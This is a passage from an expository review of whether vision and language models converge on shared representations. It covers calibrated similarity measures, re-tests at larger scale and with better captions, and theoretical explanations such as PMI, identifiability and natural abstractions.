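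Width matters most for scores such as CKA, which compares two tables of similarities. If two wide layers output only random numbers, the vectors within each layer are nearly at right angles to each other, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so CKA is high even though neither layer has learned anything.

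The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take one unit from each layer, multiply their responses to each of n inputs, and average the products. For unrelated units the average should be zero, but with n random products it typically misses by about 1/√n, and the square of the miss is about 1/n. With d₁ units in one layer and d₂ in the other there are d₁d₂ such pairs, so the squared misses add up to

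d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides this by two terms that measure each layer's similarity to itself, and these grow as √d₁ and √d₂. For layers of equal width d, the chance level is therefore of order d/n. This approximation fails once d exceeds n, and the chance level flattens out below 1. For example, two layers of pure noise, each 4,096 units wide, have a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. In the models that Huh and colleagues compared, d/n ran from 0.19 to 8. Trained networks spread their vectors over fewer directions than noise does, which lowers the chance level, but it still tends to rise with width. The neighbour score nearly avoids this problem, because two unrelated networks share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, however wide they are.

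Depth can inflate similarity scores because the score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared. A 12-layer vision model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. This inflation grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it adds to the effect of width and favours the same models.

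To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how well the same two networks score when the pairing of pictures and captions means nothing:

1. Score every pair of layers with the correct pairing, and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, which gives a list of best scores obtained by luck.
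4. Add T to the list and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of the list lies.
5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is no higher than τ.

With invented numbers, a neighbour score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02 give a calibrated score of 0.14, a small change, while a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 give 0.20. The search for the best layers has to be repeated within each shuffle, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score brings back the inflation from depth.

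Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language models' capability ranking. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud of vectors onto the other and measures the remaining gap. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no similarity after calibration. So more capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which items are close, without agreeing on how close they are. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern, although the neighbour score rose clearly only with the two larger video encoders.

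Their conclusion, the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis, is that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis. Networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. Huh and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2024, when a variant of CKA restricted to nearby items showed a clearer trend as they narrowed the neighbourhood.

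The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correction itself may have caused part of the fall. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that calibration turned a CKA trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85 for the original LLaMA family. This would mean that larger LLaMA models resemble vision models less, which nobody had proposed. They argue that the threshold in step 4 comes from whichever layers score highest by chance, and that chance scores rise with the number of directions over which a layer's vectors spread. A large model can therefore lose much of its score because of a layer unrelated to its real match. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original direction. The finding that the neighbour score survives calibration seems secure, but the finding that global similarity does not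 grow is much less so.

### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the items and uses numerical similarities. If only one of them still shows similarity between models after calibration, either difference could be the reason. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two differences, which required a score that covers all the items but ignores distances.

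They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these that two networks' trees share. In the toy example from the opening section, model A's tree is the chain dog–wolf–cat–jellyfish–octopus and model B's is cat–dog–wolf–jellyfish–octopus. Two of the four links, dog–wolf and jellyfish–octopus, are in both trees, so the score is 0.5.

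Across the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968. Both scores were above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that the models agree about which items are related across the whole collection, not just locally.

They then asked whether the lengths of the shared links agree too. Each shared link, instead of counting as 1, counts as

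w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network, and τ (here a tolerance, not the threshold used in calibration) sets how strict the test is.

| τ | Difference in length that cuts a link's weight to 37% | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
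| 0.1 | about 10% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | about 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues point out that some decline is built into the formula. The table suggests, very roughly, that shared links differ in length by about a tenth, and failing to match to within 1% is only a minor criticism of two networks trained on different kinds of data. It is more informative that larger models lost their advantage over smaller ones as the test became stricter. Greater capability seems to bring more agreement about which items belong together, but little more about exact distances. The result was similar for video and text, and for a different definition of distance that follows the local shape of each cloud of vectors.

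The claim about global structure is weaker because the tree score adds less to the neighbour score than it appears to. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. In the toy example, the trees share dog–wolf and jellyfish–octopus, which are both nearest-neighbour links. The only link between the land mammals and the sea creatures, which reflects the overall layout, is cat–jellyfish in A but wolf–jellyfish in B. Among real models, the remaining shared links are more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

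### From a thousand items to fifteen million

All the results so far come from collections of about a thousand items, where an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For example, a thousand Wikipedia pictures may include only a dozen road vehicles. Given a photo of a red hatchback taken from the front left, a vision model will list most of those vehicles as neighbours, and so will a language model given the photo's caption, because nothing else is close. A collection of millions of pictures contains thousands of cars. There, the vision model can find ten cars photographed from the front left, while the language model finds ten captions that name the same make, so the two lists may share no items even though both are sensible.

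A fixed k becomes a finer test as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million, so two networks have to agree on very small differences to share the same ten.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The neighbours did get closer. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 in the small pool to 0.91 in the pool of a million.

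When k grew with the pool, so that it was always 1% of the items, the score stayed about the same. At 15 million items, that means comparing neighbourhoods of 150,000. Similarly, on a million Wikipedia items, stronger language models no longer scored higher with k = 10, but they did with k at 1%.

Two networks that process the same kind of input continue to agree as the pool grows. The k = 1 score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. These pairs favor agreement because the two models in each come from one family. But the score between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, also held up far better than that of any image–text pair. Same-modality scores at most halved over a range in which the image–text score at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

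Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Scores still fell as the pool grew when they chose the best layers afresh at each pool size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. They also tried better text, using a Gemini model to write descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. This raised the scores at every pool size, but they still fell as the pool grew. Smaller tests with video and with audio showed the same decline.

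A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is tiny in a pool of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter. They argue that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of under 1% means the models share only coarse structure. They extend this argument to the Aristotelian hypothesis, saying that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also a coarse comparison, so the "local" similarity that survives calibration is agreement about broad categories.

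Shi and colleagues accept the numbers but attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the tenth-nearest neighbour in a larger pool lies closer to the query. They also conjecture, without proof, that as the pool grows without limit, the score should level off between 0 and 1 if both networks arrange items smoothly but differently. They expect it to go to zero if one network keeps some items well apart that the other places arbitrarily close together. A score of 0.008 is consistent with either outcome, though any level it settles at is likely to be close to zero.

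Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose pictures are sorted into 1,000 classes, to find out what kind of structure image and language models share. They compared the models with CKA and with representational similarity analysis, which here ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the rankings. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling. Image–text similarity reached 83–92% of that ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in the ranking of distances. CKA mostly reflects the largest contrasts among items, so this fits the view that the models share a broad layout. Another result also fits this view, since the agreement in rankings was 0.75 when each representation was reduced to its three strongest directions but 0.55 when the remaining directions were restored. The remaining directions contain more than noise, because models of the same modality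 have similar structure in them.

One of their results is harder to explain if vision and language models share only categories. When the models had to rank pictures within a single class, such as one dog breed, image–text agreement reached 77–85% of the ceiling, which is proportionally higher than for the whole collection. The models seem to share some finer structure, though not enough to pick the same ten neighbours out of millions.

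### Newer language models and better captions

If the hypothesized trend holds, language models released after 2024 should resemble vision models more closely than the language models in the original experiment did. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues had used and checked whether stronger, more recent models fell on it.

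Recent models did not follow the earlier trend on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their similarity to DINOv2 levelled off, and the old trend line predicted it with an R² between −1.75 and −0.58. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean no better than guessing the new models' average, so the line did worse than that guess. Excluding models with post-training made no difference. The line partly held on HellaSwag and plain text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. Koepke and colleagues give these results less weight because recent models score close to the maximum on such tests. That is reasonable, but the original experiment used text prediction as its measure, so the trend has not failed entirely.

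The captions may also contribute to the flattening. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captioned pictures. They correlated each language model's similarity score with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and similarity |
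|---|---|
| WIT (Wikipedia; short and noisy) | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26, not significant |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarized to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The trend is clearest with careful descriptions and mostly holds when they are cut to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. On DOCCI, similarity to vision models had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, but no significant correlation with accuracy on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this similarity is related to knowledge about the world rather than skill in arithmetic. In the original experiment, however, GSM8K scores did rise with similarity.

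Herbst and colleagues' result shows that noisy captions can hide a relationship that better captions reveal. It does not establish that the trend among older models continues in recent ones, which is the question Koepke and colleagues asked. Herbst and colleagues computed one correlation across several generations of models, from BLOOMZ to Qwen and DeepSeek, and a curve that rises among the older models and then flattens can still produce a correlation of 0.66. Their result also comes from samples of 1,024 items, so it has no bearing on the collapse in larger pools.

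Their most useful contribution may be a set of reference points for the score of 0.16. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. Pairs of models of the same modality reached about 0.5, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text halves were trained together to match pictures with captions, scored lower than the separately trained pairs. Matching a picture to its own caption doesn't require the two to have the same neighbours. A more recent joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored higher. So a good part of the shortfall that Huh and colleagues left unexplained came from Wikipedia's captions and from using 1 as the maximum. The rest, between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, looks like a real difference between the modalities.

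On Wikipedia items, the agreement between image and language models was strongest between late layers, though not the last ones, and Herbst and colleagues captured most of it with about 100 dimensions of the language representations, which have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

Another weakness of the original set-up is that every picture had exactly one caption. Outside such datasets, many sentences can fit one picture, and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues used data with up to 11 machine-written captions per image, or 12 generated images per text prompt, and the scores fell as they added these a few at a time. With several images per prompt, an image's nearest neighbour is usually another image made from the same prompt, but the prompt appears only once, so its nearest neighbour has to be a different prompt. The score fell even when they counted any item from the same source as a match. They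 regard this as a fault of the measure, since the models haven't changed, and it shouldn't count as evidence against convergence. It shows that the original score depended on a one-to-one pairing, which the mathematical argument for the hypothesis also assumes.

### Three readings of the same scores

On the platonic view, vision and language models are both approaching the same statistical model of the world. This accounts well for why separately trained models have so much in common, why their similarity rises with capability, and why better captions increase it. It has more trouble explaining why distances don't match, why similarity collapses in large pools, and why it levels off among recent models. The best available answer, already given in the 2024 paper, is that representations should agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. For example, a language model can't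 sort cars by angle if the captions don't mention the angle.

Koepke and colleagues tested that answer on ImageNet by lengthening the captions. Image–text agreement improved until the captions reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between vision models. They conclude that the remaining gap comes from how each kind of model organizes its information rather than from missing information. A defender of the hypothesis could reply, correctly, that even 500 words leave out most of a photograph. But this reply makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because any disagreement could then be attributed to missing information.

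On the Aristotelian reading, only the neighbourhoods converge. This reading was designed to fit the calibrated results, and it does. It must also account for why neighbours stop agreeing when there are millions of candidates. The obvious way is to define a neighbourhood as the closest 1% of a collection, but that makes the reading hard to distinguish from the third one. The same question applies to the version that You and colleagues defend, in which links agree across the whole collection but distances don't, because they also used 1,024 items.

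Koepke and colleagues argue that the models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for each species' own perceptual world. Their interpretation explains why scores hold up at k = 1% but collapse at k = 10, and why CKA gets closer to its ceiling than the ranking of distances. It also has to account for the considerable agreement within ImageNet classes and the trend that Herbst and colleagues found with good captions.

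Of the three readings, the coarse one fits the most results, provided that "coarse" allows for some structure inside categories. This convergence is weaker than the one in the title of the 2024 paper, but it isn't trivial, because DINOv2 learned from images without category labels. The claim that models are approaching a single representation has little direct support at present, but it hasn't been refuted, because no one has tested it with text that describes everything in the picture.

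*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work on neural, text, audio and visual data and concludes that meaning has the same structure across all of them. However, it rejects the platonic explanation for this shared structure because it considers the metaphysical assumptions implausible. Similarity scores can't settle that question, since they would be the same whether the structure came from the world itself or from the way people divide it up.

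Some of the researchers who disagree over the platonic and coarse readings are colleagues. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, is a co-author of Koepke's paper and has advised three of the four researchers who proposed the platonic hypothesis, but he told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He said that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain much the same information by design, whereas most of what people encounter resists translation, which is why they visit art museums and don't just read the catalogue. Isola thinks that science looks for universals, and that the cases where models converge explain more than the cases where they differ. Isola made these remarks in January 2026, before any of these re-tests came out, so he was not responding to their results. His remarks also concern what is worth studying, and someone could agree with him about that and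 still accept every number in Koepke's paper. He does know about the criticism, and Koepke's paper thanks him for discussing the disagreements openly.

### Comparisons with brains

Huh and colleagues also count similarities between networks and brains, whose representations form separately, as evidence for convergence. They cite Yamins and colleagues (2014), who found that networks that were better at recognizing objects also better predicted neural responses in the higher visual cortex, and Zhang and colleagues (2018), who found that networks judge the similarity of images much as people do, even when their training had nothing to do with human perception. They attribute these similarities to the similar tasks and data that brains and networks face. Other work they cite complicates this explanation. Conwell and colleagues (2022) found that training data has a large effect on how well a network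 matches the brain, and Antonello and Huth (2024) suggest that the match depends on how general a representation is rather than on which task produced it. The measurements have weaknesses like those in the comparison of images with text. Huh and colleagues took the practice of searching all the layers for the best match from research comparing networks with brains, and Gröger and colleagues point to studies showing that high-dimensional fits can inflate a network's apparent similarity to the brain and that the choice of measure can change which network looks most brain-like. Human influence on the training data also makes the results harder to interpret, as it does with captions, and the problem is worse for brains. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the tasks that these networks learn from, so a network may have acquired its resemblance to the human brain from them.

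## Why training might push networks toward the same representation

A similarity score does not show why two networks are similar. They may group the same pictures together because the pictures depict similar things, because both networks saw those pictures in training, or because both have the same design. Huh and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation and propose three pressures in training that would push networks toward one representation. They support each with an argument rather than a measurement, and each argument depends on a premise that is easy to miss.

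### More tasks, larger models, simpler solutions

The argument from tasks is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations. A network that only separates cats from dogs could rely on ears, fur or the furniture in the background. If it must also judge the animal's breed and age and whether it is asleep, fewer representations will work. Huh and colleagues take this argument from Cao and Yamins, whose "contravariance principle" holds that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once, since the next word may depend on grammar, geography or arithmetic.

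The argument depends on the unstated premise that the remaining solutions resemble one another. A set of solutions can shrink without its members becoming more alike. For example, every number from −2 to 2 satisfies x² ≤ 4, but only −2 and 2, the two furthest apart, satisfy x² = 4. The argument also applies only if the networks are trained on much the same tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structure and one for following lanes on a motorway might share very little.

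Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested how tasks affect similarity. They made 800,000 images, each showing a coloured shape and digit, and trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same images, varying how much their labels overlapped. With no overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each learned two attributes, one of them shared. With full overlap, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap, and the images can't explain the rise because they were the same in every condition. But the number of attributes each network learned also rose, from one to three, so the experiment doesn't show whether CKA rose because the networks shared more tasks or because each learned more of them. A test of the original argument would need two networks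 that each learn many tasks but share none.

The capacity argument assumes that there is a single best representation. On this view, small networks can't express it and learn different approximations, while larger networks can get close to it whatever their architecture. But training evaluates a network by its outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. A larger network can express more of these representations, so extra capacity could just as well make networks less similar.

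Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, varied network capacity on synthetic data. They built two "modalities" from lists of features, some shared and some unique to one side. They scrambled the second modality by passing it through a fixed network of one or more layers, then trained a separate encoder on each modality. When the label depended only on shared features, the similarity between the two encoders' representations rose as the second encoder became deeper relative to the scrambling network. When the label depended heavily on unique features, extra depth barely increased the similarity. Capacity seems to let a network undo a difference in format, but it can't supply information that the input lacks.

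A bias toward simplicity is thought to select among the many representations that fit the data. Deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that this tendency strengthens with size. Some of it comes from deliberate penalties, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and some from gradient training itself. The argument assumes that the same solutions are simple for networks of different designs, which isn't obvious. A convolutional network's sliding filters can detect a pattern anywhere in an image without learning it separately for each position, whereas a transformer largely has to learn to do this. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) offers theoretical support for the broader idea that agents learning from similar data should share some internal structure, but it doesn't test whether simplicity is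 the reason. The closest thing to a direct test, a theorem about a much simpler kind of network, only partly supports the simplicity argument.

### Learning which things occur together

Huh and colleagues also derive what networks might converge on, for one idealized kind of learner. Their world is a sequence of separate events. P(a, b) is the probability that two events close together in time are a and b, and P(a) is the probability of a on its own. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell real pairs, which occurred close together, from fake pairs, whose members the experimenter drew independently. The derivation has four steps:

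1. If real and fake pairs are equally common, the odds that the pair (a, b) is real are P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)).
2. The learner scores each pair by the dot product f(a) · f(b), and training pushes this score toward the logarithm of those odds, give or take a constant.
3. A learner that succeeds completely therefore has f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] is the pointwise mutual information. It is positive for events that occur together more often than chance, and negative for events that do so less often.
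4. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share either. Then the probabilities are the same whether one counts events, pictures or words. An image learner and a text learner end up with the same kernel, up to a constant.

For example, a camera and a logbook at a harbour might both record the weather every hour. The weather is either rain or sun, each half the time. Two neighbouring hours are both rainy with probability 0.4, both sunny with probability 0.4, rain then sun with probability 0.1, and sun then rain with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.47, when the two hours have the same weather, and log(0.1 / 0.25), or about −0.92, when they differ. The photographs and the words "rain" and "sun" give the same PMI values.

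A learner can reproduce this table with one number per event. With c at about 0.22, the like pairs should score about 0.7 and the unlike pairs about −0.7. Representing rain as 0.83 and sun as −0.83 produces these scores.

Now suppose half of the rainy hours are snowy instead, and the log-keeper writes "wet" for both rain and snow. Rain and snow seldom fall in neighbouring hours. Each probability in this table is for one order of the pair.

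| Neighbouring hours | Probability | PMI in photographs | PMI in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun, sun | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| sun, rain | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| sun, snow | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| rain, rain | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| snow, snow | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| rain, snow | 0.02 | −1.14 | 0.47 |

The image learner now places rain further from snow than from sun, while the text learner has a single vector for rain and snow. More training won't bring their representations closer, because each learner already reproduces its own table perfectly. Both still separate sun from wet weather, a coarse agreement much like the one Koepke and colleagues found between real image and language models.

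The derivation also makes a less-discussed assumption, that both learners encounter any given event equally often. A log-keeper who writes only when the weather is unusual would produce a different table, even if they had a separate word for every kind of weather. Photographers and writers choose their subjects in the same way. The result also applies only to contrastive learners that have reached their optimum, although Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks trained to predict missing pieces learn similar statistics.

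Huh and colleagues present the analysis as a starting point for a fuller theory and support it with a study of colour. They counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs and built a representation from the PMI. The resulting layout of colours resembled those in human perception and in language models trained only on text. Colour is a favourable case because colours and colour words correspond fairly closely. For representations in general, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is.

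### When the objective fixes the representation

A training objective identifies a representation if every network that does perfectly on it must have the same representation, up to some simple transformation. The PMI derivation is a result of this type, because two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

A second identifiability result covers networks that choose among many possible outputs, as language models do. Roeder, Metz and Kingma set it out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). Such a network gives word y, after text x, a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is its final vector for the text and g(y) is a vector it stores for the word. Comparing y with some fixed reference word y₀ gives

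log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Now take a second network of the same width, with vectors f′ and g′, that assigns exactly the same probabilities. The left-hand side is the same for both, so

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every word y. If the word vectors vary in enough directions, these equations have one solution for f′(x), and it has the form f′(x) = A f(x), with the same matrix A for every text. The two final layers are linear maps of each other.

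Functional similarity can force representational similarity, but only if the networks give the same probability to every word after every text. Giving the same answer to every question is not enough. Separately trained models never meet this condition, and even models with nearly the same probabilities can have very different representations if their word vectors hardly vary in some directions. When the condition does hold, the representations match only up to a linear map, which is convergence only in the permissive sense that Yao and colleagues warn about.

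The training objective alone determines almost nothing about the representations in earlier layers. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows this for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If one direction in the third layer of a trained network is doubled and the fourth layer halves it again, the output is unchanged, but inputs that differ in that direction are further apart in the third layer. Any such offsetting change is possible, so nearly all of the solutions with the lowest possible error differ in their internal geometry. This is a problem for the capacity argument, because even if all networks reach the optimum, something other than the objective must determine which solution each one reaches.

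In Ziyin and Chuang's model, the training method makes the choice. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights in steps, each based on a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, it minimizes

average error + η · average squared size of the gradient

where η reflects the step size and the gradient is the change in weights that a single example calls for. The second term decides between solutions with equal error, and favours those on which individual examples pull least. For each possible trade between two layers, exactly one setting minimizes it. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer then has the same representation, up to rotation and scale. This holds across networks with different widths, depths and starting weights, and even when one network sees its inputs through an arbitrary invertible linear distortion, which stands in for a different modality.

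They say that this cause matches none of the three proposed pressures. It involves only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler than another. A preference for small gradients could itself be called a preference for simplicity, which would make the disagreement partly about words. But weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as a source of simplicity bias, destroys the alignment in this model. Anyone making the simplicity argument therefore needs to specify which kind of simplicity they mean.

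The theorem implies that any layer should match any other, but Wolfram and Schein found that layers of real language models match mainly at similar depths. The proof also requires both networks to learn the same labels. The theorem predicts that transforming the labels for one network will break the alignment, but Ziyin and Chuang say no experiment has yet confirmed this. The prediction would matter for comparing image models with language models, which have different targets as well as different inputs.

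### Information that matters at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at a related idea from physics. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle is all one needs to know about it to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions magnify small uncertainties until individual molecules can't be usefully predicted, but the total energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that in most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a short summary, and that given these summaries, the remaining details of distant systems are independent of one another.

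The natural abstraction hypothesis makes two further claims. One is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as "tree" or "car". The other is that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regarded this last claim as largely a matter for theorems, and said that researchers did not yet have the tools to test the hypothesis as a whole. (Whether it extends to human values is a separate question.)

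The natural abstraction hypothesis differs from the PMI derivation in what it predicts two learners will share. PMI assigns a number to every pair of observations and so fixes a geometry. Natural abstraction concerns which facts a learner keeps, not how far apart the learner places them. Two networks could both record the gear's angle, one in a pair of units and the other as a faint pattern across hundreds. Their CKA might be low, but the hypothesis would still hold. It also doesn't require one-to-one observations. A camera and a microphone pick up very different things about a gearbox, but the speed of rotation may be recoverable from either.

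*Natural Latents* (2025) states conditions that guarantee one learner's hidden variable can be translated into another's. Roughly, the variable must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and it must be recoverable from each part alone. The bias of a bent coin is an example. Two batches of a thousand tosses are independent once one knows the bias, and either batch is enough to estimate it. The paper proves that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. It can't prove that trained networks will learn such variables, but it offers the intuition that a predictor with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough for its predictions. Other researchers have checked some of the mathematics. Their review, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), includes a formal proof of Wentworth's earlier Telephone theorem, which describes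 what information survives over long distances.

One objection is that people have nearly identical brains but still use different concepts. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency stop. Another commenter suggests separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set. Wentworth replies that minds needn't use all the same abstractions. For example, people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. In this view, though, abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow have the same one rather than two slightly different ones. This would help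 explain how people learn a word from a handful of examples. The reply also weakens the hypothesis considerably, because it makes shared concepts depend on having similar things to predict.

### Shared data and shared designs

A simpler explanation is that developers train similar models on similar data. Li, Vu and colleagues note that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and that several were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. If this is the main cause, convergence reflects common practice in the AI industry, and a developer who used different data could end up with a rather different model.

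Models can also become more alike by learning from each other. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. A model can also learn another's patterns indirectly, from generated text in its training data. It is hard to tell how much this contributes to convergence, because developers seldom disclose how much of their data other models generated.

Researchers' habits may matter as well. Huh and colleagues suggest that a shared aim of matching human performance could steer models toward human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips. Both would reduce the variety of models available to compare.

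*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Trained models had a CKA of 0.612 with one another, but models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes their representations less similar.

The number for trained models is much weaker evidence of convergence if untrained models score higher. However, a higher untrained score doesn't show that architecture caused the 0.612. An untrained network mostly passes along crude facts about its input, such as which words two texts share, so two untrained networks could easily agree about those. Training may replace this agreement with a less complete but entirely learned agreement about meaning. Chance also inflates CKA more than the other scores in wide networks.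 Other measures give the opposite result. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found very few matching neurons between untrained networks, and Bansal and colleagues found that an untrained network stitches badly into a trained one.

### What happens when the training data differ

The explanations make different predictions about networks with disjoint training data. Disjoint datasets have no items in common, but they may still cover the same kinds of subjects, like two halves of one photo archive, or differ in subject as well, like an archive of street scenes and an archive of X-rays.

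| If similarity comes from | No shared items, same subject matter | Different subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the world (tasks, capacity, PMI) | It survives, given enough data | It falls |
| Natural abstractions | It survives | It survives for concepts that both data sets call for |
| Shared training items | It falls sharply | It falls sharply |
| Shared architecture and methods | It survives | It largely survives, until the designs differ too |

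Simplicity bias belongs with the first row if both data sets have the same simplest fit. Training on another model's outputs works like sharing training items, except that it can link two models whose original data had nothing in common.

Li, Vu and colleagues varied the share of training items that networks had in common from none to all, keeping data set size, task and architecture the same. They tested image classifiers, small language models, and a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. In nearly every case, CKA rose steadily with the overlap, both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones. Shared items therefore make networks more alike, but they are not the only cause. Li, Vu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on disjoint sets of faces were still significantly similar.

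They also compare the causes, using the mutual information between the amount of overlap and the CKA score. It was 0.360 for shared items, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both rose together. Mutual information measures how predictably similarity follows overlap, not how much it rises, and the task experiment used different images from the other two, so these results don't establish that tasks matter more than data. It is also uncertain whether the effect of shared items carries over to large models. Two small samples can differ a good deal by chance, but these differences average out as samples grow, so two disjoint halves of the web might be nearly interchangeable. Li, Vu and colleagues say their models are too small to settle this.

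Tjandrasuwita and colleagues varied how much the inputs have in common. In their artificial data, the label always depended on the same number of features, but the number of those features unique to one modality varied. As that number grew, the highest similarity that any pair of encoders reached fell. They then repeated the Wikipedia comparison of vision and language models after deleting random characters from the captions and replacing random pixels with noise, and the highest similarity fell again. The second experiment shows less than the first because damaging both inputs removes shared information without adding useful information unique to either one.

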